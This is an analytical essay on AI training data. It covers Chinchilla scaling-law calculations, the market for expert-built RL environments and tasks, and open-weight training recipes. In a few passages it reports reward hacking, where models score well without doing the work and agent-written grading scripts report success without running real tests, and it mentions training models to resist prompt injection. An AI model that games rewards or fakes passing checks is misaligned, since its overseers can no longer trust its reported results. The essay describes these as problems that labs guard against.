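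Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), modelled the loss of a language model, meaning how badly it predicts unseen text, as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having too little data. The computation needed for training is about 6 × N × D. Researchers call this a Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team built with it.

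Start with a model whose developers have split their computing budget between parameters and data in the best way. Raising N by 1% then means cutting D by 1%. At the best split, a small shift either way makes no difference to the loss, which requires that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So the parameter penalty is b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to fill its place without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller dataset that gives the original loss, then

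B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the reduction in data needed is about 8.5-fold. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They corrected the constants to about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a 7.1-fold reduction, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly too high. A model with 20 times the parameters, to match the brain's synapses, would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of four.

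The formula assumes, however, that the starting model had the best split, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, and many models don't. Llama 3 8B had about 1,875. Its developers could have used the same computation to train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Companies deliberately train small models on more data than the best split calls for, because a small model costs less to run.

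Take a model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal tokens, which is almost exactly the position of Llama 3 8B. The parameter penalty goes up by 10^a and the data penalty goes down by 10^b. Replacing this model with an infinitely large one saves

10 × [(b/a) × 10^a + 10^(−b)]^(1/b)

| Starting point and change | Saving with the original constants | Saving with the corrected constants |
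|---|---|---|
| Best split, 20 times the parameters | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Best split, unlimited parameters | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Ten times the tokens and a tenth of the parameters, then unlimited parameters | about 200-fold | about 160-fold |

The saving is much larger in the last case because the small model had nearly reached the limit of what a model its size can learn, so it gained very little from the last several trillion tokens. Which row applies to the best current models depends on numbers that companies keep secret. Patel guesses 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, which gives 20 tokens per parameter and makes the tenfold figure about right. If frontier models are closer to Llama 3 8B, the tenfold figure is too low by a factor of about 20.

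Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which seems correct for the best split. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model has far too many or too few tokens for its size. Their replacement raises the sum of the two penalties to a power estimated from the data. That power cancels out of the calculation above, so the same formulas apply with new values of a and b. Their two full sets of training runs give savings of about 2.7- and 7.7-fold from the best split, and about 120- and 160-fold from the overtrained position.

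All of these numbers come from applying the formula far outside the range of the evidence for it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for a handful of models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and they left these out. Counting each synapse as a parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language would have 0.000002 tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that predictions from the Chinchilla formula get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it.

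Few experiments combine many parameters with little data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing. Under ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it started to memorise its data. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes more parameters always help. A much stronger penalty on large weights fixed the problem, and the team then estimated that an infinitely large model would match the ordinary method with 2.3 times less data. Their baseline model had already read the same text several times, so the number isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but it doesn't suggest that savings could reach a factor of thousands.

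How much data a model needs also depends on how it is trained. A scaling law describes one training method, and a different method could follow a different curve. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve from today's models. Gwern proposes training enormous models on small, varied datasets with very large updates, in the hope that this will keep them from settling into memorising and force them to find general rules, but rates the idea "unlikely".

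### Three readings of the gap

Size can't account for most of the difference in tokens. For Llama 3 8B, adjusting for size divides the 75,000-fold gap by 160 to 200, which leaves a factor of about 400. For a model with 100 trillion tokens and the best split, it divides the 500,000-fold gap by only 7 to 8.5, which leaves a factor of at least 59,000. How people explain the remaining gap depends on what they think the brain is doing.

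The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects someone to discover a much better learning algorithm. Byrnes guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly whatever people can, will need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. The data gap is not the main reason for this guess. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI requires, and argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite its 100 trillion synapses.

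Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, starts from the same gap and argues that AGI is far off because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes considers this compatible with his own view. Both think that current methods lack something fundamental, but they differ on how worried people should be about what happens when someone finds it. It is hard to predict when that discovery will come.

Another view is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. The usual examples compare an educated adult with an untrained network, or a sighted child with a model trained only on text. AI companies have also had little reason to economise on data while the internet supplied it almost for free. On this view, methods researchers already know, such as larger models or practice inside a learned simulation, will close the rest of the gap. Nearly all of these methods use more computation per example.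 If that is right, a company with enough computing power can make up for a shortage of data, but training AGI on a gaming graphics card is unlikely to work.

The comparisons are unfair in some ways, but it is unclear whether that explains most of the gap. Prior knowledge and sensory experience would have to account for a factor of several hundred for Llama 3 8B and tens of thousands for the largest models. Dubey and colleagues, who measured this most directly, found a factor of about ten. Byrnes also proposes a good test for anyone who thinks the ingredients are already known. Any existing general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years on books, videos and virtual worlds, and then get 30 hours of driving lessons. If that produced a competent driver, Byrnes argues, somebody would have done it already, since it would be far easier than what the car companies have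 been doing. One reply is that such a model would be too large to run on a car's computer. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the model would learn to drive in 30 hours.

### The gap for one more skill

The ratio of trillions to millions hardly matters for estimating how many experts a company needs to teach a model its next skill. The model has already learned English, arithmetic and a working knowledge of accounting from those trillions of tokens, so the company doesn't have to teach it these again. The scaling-law calculation doesn't help with the estimate either, because it is about predicting text in general, not how many examples a model needs to learn to build a workbook.

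Evolution and eyesight don't explain the gap either. They could explain why a newborn has an advantage over a network with random weights, but a pretrained model also has a head start. Patel makes the same point to people who appeal to evolution.

In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, the agent that needed 4 million inputs had never seen a ladder or a key. A pretrained model has read about both, so it is closer to the people who played the undisguised game and should need far fewer attempts than the agent did. Within a session, it often does. Examples include Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and a test, listed by Gwern, in which models learn to translate a language they don't know from a single grammar book.

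Patel's comparison with a hundred professors is about training a skill into the weights, and it is fair only if the student and the model have to reach the same standard. A student who has learned from one professor usually writes clumsy code for a while, but a company wants a model that is reliable for millions of customers with different needs. Some of the hundred experts are probably there to cover more cases and catch rare mistakes, and an employer who wanted that breadth and reliability from a person would also pay for years of further experience.

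A better test would teach an educated adult and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar skill to the same level, and count their attempts separately from the expert material they used. The spreadsheet experiment by Pan and colleagues provides the model's half of this comparison. Qwen improved slowly per attempt, but its 11 old workbooks are not obviously more expert material than a bank would give a trainee, who would also have colleagues to ask. A model can make hundreds of times as many attempts as a person without needing any more from experts.

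## What do AI companies buy from human experts?

AI companies pay experts to invent tasks for models, write solutions, set grading rules, and grade models' answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the usual process. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) Software engineers build an environment, such as a copy of a tax program. Accountants then design tasks for a model to do in it, write the expected solutions, and decide what earns a reward. On some projects the experts write and explain a full solution, which is close to an expert trajectory, while on others they write grading rubrics.

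### Who sells expert work?

Labs find most of these people through data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake, several of which began as job-matching services. These companies used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, and now sell RL environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the big companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire.

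More than 35 smaller companies specialise in building environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel. One of them, Deeptune, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor bought it in 2026, according to a funding announcement by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

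The newest revenue figures come from Kourabi and Patel, the investor-research firm Sacra, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

| Company | Latest annualised revenue | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion (end of October 2026) | $760 million (end of 2025) | Sacra |
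| Surge | Nearly $1 billion (January 2026) | None | Kourabi and Patel |
| Handshake, AI training only | Nearly $1 billion (2026) | $550 million (January 2026) | The Information |
| Snorkel AI | More than $350 million (September 2026) | About $20 million (a year before) | CNA |

Together these four companies take in a little over $5 billion a year, though the figures come from different months. Mercor's figure is everything its customers pay, and Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that 60 to 70% of that goes to the contractors. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

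Mercor's growth probably overstates the growth of the whole market. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several labs mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for. Some of Mercor's new business is likely work that Scale lost.

But sellers' revenue leaves out what labs spend on producing data themselves. OpenAI is building its own human-data team to avoid paying suppliers' margins, and xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. Labs also use computing power to produce data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute, which would be worth billions of dollars a year at each company.

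### How Project Mercury works

OpenAI's Project Mercury pays former investment bankers to teach its models financial modelling. It is the best-documented purchase of expert work for training. El Chmouri's account draws on internal documents and a person familiar with the project. Applicants discussed their résumés with a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took one test on financial statements and another on building financial models. Those who passed earned $150 an hour. Many had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, but some were still studying for an MBA.

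Each contractor wrote a request in plain language and then carried it out in Excel. The requests covered deals such as restructurings and stock-market listings, and the workbooks had to follow the industry's conventions, down to the size of the margins. The workbooks were reviewed and corrected before they went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said only that it uses experts "to improve and evaluate" its models, and that outside suppliers recruit and pay them.

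El Chmouri gives no total cost, but we can estimate one. If 100 contractors each submit one workbook a week, they produce 5,200 a year. Their pay would come to $3.9 million at five hours per workbook, the minimum for tasks in Vals AI's test, or $21 million at 27 hours, the average in Sonwalkar's DeepFinance. If the suppliers keep about the same share as Mercor does, OpenAI would pay between $6 million and $32 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so even $32 million would be less than 0.2% of that.

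OpenAI may also get more than one task from each workbook. If it got ten, as Pan and colleagues did from each of theirs, a year of Project Mercury would supply 52,000 tasks.

### What would a billion dollars buy?

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several people Barber and Denain interviewed. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A task made for only one customer costs four or five times as much as one the seller can offer to several labs.

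The environment is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train an agent that uses a web browser. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a lab uses it for 300, the simple copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and the complex one adds $1,000. The lab can also reuse the copy for its next model.

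Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year, according to a September 2025 news report that Barber and Denain cite. Spent entirely on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 at $2,000 each or 5 million at $200 each.

Training on that many tasks would cost more than buying them. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of a single task. They expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and assumed 64 rollouts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens:

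500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480

A lab uses a task in several training runs, some of them experiments. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |

A lab that bought only the cheapest tasks would therefore need to spend 12 times as much on computing as on data. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A data budget of $1 billion would be 2.5% of that. It would be a larger share of spending on model development alone, since the $40 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers. For example, it would be about 5% of OpenAI's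 projected $19 billion for research and development.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should pay for better tasks. At the prices above, a $200 task costs a total of $2,600 once the lab has trained on it, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. So even though the second task's price is ten times as high, it is worth buying if the model learns at least about 70% more from it.

The estimate has some weak points. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they gain if labs believe them. The $15 was the price customers paid to use Grok 4, not the cost of running it. Erdil and colleagues defend this by arguing that a lab could have sold the same computing power to customers. The length of the rollouts matters even more. The tasks they were seeing at the time took about 100,000 tokens, which brings the lifetime cost down to $480. A model would then have to learn about 3.6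 times as much from the $2,000 task as from the $200 one. The argument for expensive tasks is fairly weak for short rollouts and gets stronger as rollouts get longer.

### Are experts scarce, or just hard to manage?

A lab that spends tens of billions on computing could afford several times as much data. The people who build environments say money isn't the only limit, but they disagree about what else is.

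Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. He told the publication Transformer that human expertise heavily limits the work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems. The supply of these people is limited, and McIntyre says a company that tries to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

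One of the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed said nearly the opposite, that experts are not that hard to find but managing them and checking their work is hard. Both could be right about their own fields, since former bankers, of whom Project Mercury found more than 100, far outnumber top prompt-injection specialists. Pay also varies a lot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, compared with the $150 an hour that bankers got a year earlier. A high wage doesn't prove a shortage, though, because lawyers can earn a lot elsewhere.

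Checking is slow because tasks can go wrong in several ways. Models may find a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might copy the fix from a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations". A task may also be impossible, so the lab can't learn anything about the model from a pass rate of zero unless another expert has solved the task. Contractors may also secretly use an AI model to do their work, so that the lab pays expert rates for something it could have generated itself.

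Another founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. If that is typical, doubling the budget would not quickly double the supply of good tasks.

AI could loosen this limit. Snorkel's experts still devise the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, but AI models now do much of the checking. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will involve some human input for the foreseeable future, and will also need synthetic and automated methods to keep up. Snorkel sells that combination, so Ratner would benefit if both claims were true. Some companies also have models write the rubrics, but people still wrote most of them in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel.

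Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to sell datasets. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that the need for data will grow so much that labs will have to spend more than $100 billion collecting it in the coming years. He thinks models generalise poorly and existing datasets barely cover most of the skills that matter economically. One of his first products is for complex bioinformatics analyses, where even then-current models such as GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 30% of the time.

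Ho points out that even if a lab records an expert doing a job well, it often can't tell whether a different approach would also have worked. A grader that rewards only the expert's approach would penalize good alternatives. This is a reason to think that recordings alone won't be enough, and that experts will also have to judge approaches that nobody took. McIntyre is also doubtful about recordings, because he thinks footage of experts at work is too unstructured for current training methods to use as it is.

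Both men sell data, so they have a commercial reason to say that labs need more of it. But $100 billion is only about two and a half years of Anthropic's compute spending at the late-2026 rate. At $2,000 per task, it would buy 50 million tasks, or about 62,000 for each of the roughly 800 occupations that Foody counts in the United States. Several large companies could together afford that over a few years, but it is much less clear that anyone could check so many tasks.

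### Does the spending show that models need demonstrations?

Like the job listings that Patel cites, the spending shows only that AI companies think expert input is worth its price. The input doesn't have to help much to be worth buying when a task costs less than the computing. Finding out whether it was necessary would require training the same model with and without it.

The spending also doesn't show that companies are buying mostly expert demonstrations, because none of the revenue figures separates demonstrations from tasks and rubrics. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* puts the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, but has no separate figure for RL environments.

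The limited evidence about environments suggests that labs use them mostly for practice. Barber and Denain report that their main use is reinforcement learning (RL). An employee at one seller estimated that requests for RL outnumber requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. Labs also fine-tune models on successful attempts in these environments, usually the model's own. Fine-tuning is more common at labs that are behind the leaders, because running RL at a large scale is difficult. Sellers can't always see how customers use the environments. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether labs were using them for RL or to produce examples to imitate, the founder said that would be hard to answer.

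AI companies still buy demonstrations from human experts. Forethought describes companies such as Scale AI moving from crowds of ordinary workers to credentialed experts, who produce both demonstrations and environments. The solutions with explanations that Kourabi and Patel describe would also count as demonstrations.

Some of what experts supply is knowledge of how a particular company works, which isn't really a skill. Foody says models lack two kinds of knowledge: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. The second kind differs between companies, so a lab can't buy it once and use it for all of them. But much of it can be written down, so a model could read it at the start of a session, as with the bank's template in the spreadsheet example.

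### Does each skill take hundreds of experts?

Patel claims in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that at least hundreds of experts work on each skill, writing example answers and rubrics and explaining their reasoning. Project Mercury comes fairly close, with more than 100 people, although modeling a restructuring and modeling a stock-market listing could count as separate skills. About 500 bankers contributed to BankerToolBench, but it is a test. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for the narrower skills on Patel's list, such as polishing Word files.

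Mercor's size gives a rough check. In February 2026 the company had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Business Insider. If every skill took 300 people, Mercor could have staffed about 100 skills at once. (Foody's announcement puts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but few of them can be working at any one time. The $4 million a day that Mercor was paying out by July would come to less than a dollar each.)

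Headcount is also a poor measure of how much work the experts do. Mercor's payments in February averaged $50 per contractor per day, which pays for half an hour of work at $100 an hour, the top rate Minfin gives. At that pace, 300 contractors do about as much work as 26 full-time employees, or perhaps twice that if the average rate is nearer $50 an hour. Patel's number could be right for the most valuable skills, and a medium-sized company could still afford the team.

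Those 300 contractors would earn about $5.5 million in a year, and Mercor's customers would pay around $8.4 million for them. A team like that for each of 800 occupations would cost $6.7 billion a year, not much more than the four companies in the table already take in together. But an occupation involves more than one skill. If each occupation needed separate teams for ten skills, the bill would be $67 billion a year, well above what Anthropic spends on compute. The cost of teaching models the whole economy depends heavily on how many skills a lab has to teach separately.

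## How much of a published training recipe comes from human experts?

Leading American AI companies disclose little about how they train their models, so it is hard to tell how much the expert data they buy contributes. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish far more. Their recent technical reports describe recipes that rely on a huge amount of skilled human work, such as code changes, company filings and spreadsheets. People did most of that work for purposes other than training AI, and AI models then turned it into training tasks, graders and worked examples. But many of those AI models came from other developers, who may have paid for expert data.

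### What people wrote and what models wrote

Three reports from autumn 2026 are detailed enough to compare. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, covers six models with up to 375 billion parameters. The others are *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Recipe and stage | What people wrote | What models wrote | Filter or grader | Amount |
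|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific papers | Solutions, rewrites, reasoning | Removal of text that matches test questions | About 10 trillion synthetic tokens |
| K2-Horizon, office work to imitate | Public documents, office files from code repositories | Requests, and attempts to carry them out | Checks on format and behaviour | About 484,000 attempts |
| K2-Horizon, RL on coding | Code changes and their tests | Instructions, environments, graders | Tests that fail before the human change and pass after it | 38,000 environments, out of 64,000 that worked |
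| K2-Horizon, science tasks | Stack Exchange posts, research papers | Tasks, reference solutions, graders | Deliberately wrong answers, which must score zero, and review by a second model | 9,220 tasks |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, RL | Programming-contest problems, company filings | Questions about the filings | Tests, judge models, a model of human preferences | About 983,000 rollouts (120 updates of 8,192) |
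| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RL | Work sessions of staff and partners, public code | Tasks, imitation business software, graders | Trial attempts, then inspection and repair by other models | Millions of environments running at once |

Programming suits this approach unusually well because programmers leave records of how they work. A pull request, a proposed change to a shared project, shows the code before and after, the edits in between and often the discussion, but rarely what the programmer was thinking. The K2-Horizon team gave about 21 million real pull requests to another developer's model, Qwen3.5, and had it invent the missing thoughts before each edit. This produced 14.6 million documents that read like a programmer working through a task. They are close to expert trajectories, but the team didn't have to hire programmers to record them.

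Bankers don't leave a public record like this, so for office work the K2-Horizon team had to start from finished files. They collected about 115,000 public documents, including 19,597 Excel workbooks. A model wrote a request to go with the files, typically as a memo to an employee, and other models carried it out. For finance, NVIDIA similarly had a model write analysts' questions about the filings of large American companies.

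An older recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows what goes into an ordinary chatbot. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the recipe and lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. The largest fine-tuning set it lists has 302,406 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats in which people wrote the questions and a chatbot wrote the answers. The smallest has 69 "hardcoded" examples, presumably fixed answers about the model itself.

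### How DeepSeek's agents build a coding task

DeepSeek's pipeline for coding tasks starts with a real project. Some projects come from sessions in which staff or outside partners were using a coding agent, and DeepSeek keeps the sessions that were very complex or that its model handled badly. Others are popular public repositories. AI agents then do the following:

1. One agent checks that the project runs in an isolated container and that a program could check the result. It picks a point in the project's history to start from, designs a substantial change, and lists which new behaviour should work afterwards and which old behaviour must not break.
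2. Another agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, tries them out, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads their attempts alongside the tests. It looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and openings for reward hacking.
5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts any tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another inspection.

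DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. It rechecks old tasks whenever a training run produces new attempts at them.

People still decide much of what the model practises. DeepSeek's staff use its latest model in their own jobs and report large numbers of failures. The company builds imitations of the business software that appears in their sessions, then recreates the failures so that the model can practise on them. The staff need to recognise bad work, but they don't have to write a rubric or demonstrate how to do the task correctly.

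Developers also filter tasks by difficulty, because a model learns little when all its attempts at a task score close to the group average. *KARL* (2026), a recipe for training models to search documents, has a model write its own questions and drops those it solves on nearly every attempt or almost none. NVIDIA measures the difficulty of each of its finance questions to decide whether to use it for supervised fine-tuning or RL.

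DeepSeek and NVIDIA both finish with on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own attempt and a teacher model rates every token of it. In NVIDIA's version, each token's advantage is

advantage = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 40%, the advantage is about 1.4, and training makes that token more likely. If both gave it the same chance, the advantage is zero. This method can give a bad formula a negative score at the point where the student wrote it, whereas a failed RL rollout doesn't show the model where it went wrong. NVIDIA trained several specialised teachers for this stage from its own model, and DeepSeek used more than 40.

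### Graders that no expert has checked

The grader is the weak point of automatic task generation. The agents that built K2-Horizon's coding environments also wrote the grading scripts, and in early runs these scripts often reported success without running any real tests. The team added checks for known tricks, and then a second model to read each script and confirm that its results differed before and after the human programmer's fix.

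Errors are harder to spot when the reference solution and the grader of a science task share the same wrong formula. The reference solution passes and every correct answer fails, so the task looks extremely hard. The K2-Horizon team found that these shared mistakes were the leading reason tasks wrongly scored zero out of four. They now trust a zero only after an independent program has put the expected answer back into the original problem and confirmed that it fits. On one materials-science task the zero was real, because all four attempts had divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion instead of multiplying.

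An expert in the field might have caught these errors. A program can replace the expert when it can compute the answer, which is why the science pipeline rejects proofs, opinions and answers in prose. A program can't judge a memo to a client as easily. The team therefore trained on most attempts without checking that they were correct, reasoning that even a wrong attempt shows how to explore, plan and recover from errors. They replayed the correct ones near the end of training. So for office work, the quality of the examples depends mostly on which model produced them.

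People also had to keep the task-writing agents from repeating themselves. Several agents working on materials science kept returning to the same two kinds of calculation until the team gave each agent its own subfield. But this supervision costs much less per task than having experts write the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, and at those prices 38,000 coding environments would cost between $7.6 million and $76 million.

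### Whose expertise is in the teacher?

Suppose one company pays bankers to write spreadsheet tasks and rubrics, and its model learns from them to check that the balance sheet balances before it hands over a workbook. A second developer gives that model 10,000 spreadsheet requests and trains a new model on recordings of what it does. The new model learns to check the balance sheet too. The second developer could truthfully report that it hired no bankers, even though its model learned the habit indirectly from bankers' work.

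The K2-Horizon and Nemotron reports name the outside teachers they used. K2-Horizon's roughly 484,000 attempts at office tasks all came from other developers' models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supplied 220,000 of them, and most of the rest came from an earlier Kimi model. Kimi K3 was also NVIDIA's main teacher for reasoning, replacing the DeepSeek model that had taught *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The student kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's examples, whereas it had largely stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek's. DeepSeek itself seems to have used mostly its own models as teachers, since its report says the best teacher for a field may come from a different stage of model development.

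A teacher model's name doesn't reveal how much expert data went into it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) looked at technical reports on five leading open-weight model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All five reports describe synthetic data as the core of RL for agents, but the developers neither released that data nor explained in detail how they made it. The largest Chinese labs' reported spending with American data-labelling firms suggests that some of the teacher models learned from paid experts, though nobody outside these companies can say how much.

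Expertise can also enter a recipe through the grader. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained NVIDIA's finished model with RL on five sets of expert-written tasks, without demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded the results on four of the sets, so whatever it learned from OpenAI's experts about good work could affect which attempts were rewarded.

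The same experiment is some of the best evidence that automatic recipes leave gaps for experts to fill. RL on the expert-built tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. On AutomationBench, which tests office tasks across several business programs, its score rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. But Mehta and Chen work at Surge, which sells such tasks, and they did not train a second copy of the model on the same number of machine-written tasks. DeepSeek reports that its V4-Flash model scored 37.7% on AutomationBench and its later V4.1-Flash scored 54.8%. Between the two, DeepSeek rebuilt its pipeline for generating tasks, but it also changed the architecture and nearly doubled the number of parameters. Neither result shows how much better expert-built tasks are than machine-written ones.

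A student model isn't strictly limited to what its teacher can do. The K2-Horizon team reran the tasks that a model had failed, this time with an adviser, another model that could see the reference solution and the hidden tests. The adviser added hints to the solver's reasoning without revealing the answer. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%. For coding tasks built from pull requests, the reference solution is a programmer's fix, so the adviser could draw on existing human work instead of needing an expert to instruct the model live.

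Still, the resulting models are weakest roughly where one would expect if expertise were scarce. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose science-oriented tasks need expert-level knowledge, it scored 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Claude Opus 5. K2-Horizon's largest model also falls furthest behind on expert-level science. But size could also explain this. DeepSeek's model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token it writes, and DeepSeek says pretraining largely determines how much a model knows.

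These recipes do show that developers don't each need their own experts for every skill. Once one good model has a skill, other models can acquire much of it for the price of running that model. The economy might therefore need only one set of expert data per skill, rather than one for each company.

### Does catching up show that data drives progress?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel concludes that data must be the main driver of AI progress, because developers copy one another so easily. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. A follower can collect data by sending questions to a rival's public interface, but can't get its hyperparameters, training tricks or small architecture improvements that way. If those were behind most of the progress, he argues, catching up would be harder than it is.

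The lag is short on some tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 came out, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek measured Kimi K3 at 12.6%, about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's score.

Even where followers catch up quickly, that doesn't establish Patel's conclusion. A model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its size, architecture and computing power. If a lab discovered a training trick that improved its model's answers, a rival could catch up quickly by training on those answers, without learning the trick.

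Methods also spread more easily than Patel assumes. NVIDIA trains with GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, and DeepSeek calls its own post-training standard practice.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits "essentially all" of the gains in post-training to better synthetic data and environments. This supports Patel less than it seems to, because DeepSeek deliberately left its training algorithms unchanged, so they could hardly have produced the gains. Researchers also had to invent an elaborate pipeline to produce the data, which makes it hard to separate data from method.

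*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which sounds like the opposite of Patel's conclusion. The paper compares 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. Its regression predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. Whatever these don't explain counts as an effect of the particular model.

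The scores are in log-odds, where going from 50% to 73% correct is one unit. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 units. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold increases, from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.79 gives the 2.9 units in the table.

| Factor | What it covers | Change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
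|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of parameters and training tokens | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | Improvements across the whole field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | Private methods, better datasets, teacher models | +0.3 |
| The particular model | Everything else, such as fine-tuning choices | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | Rise in score from 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

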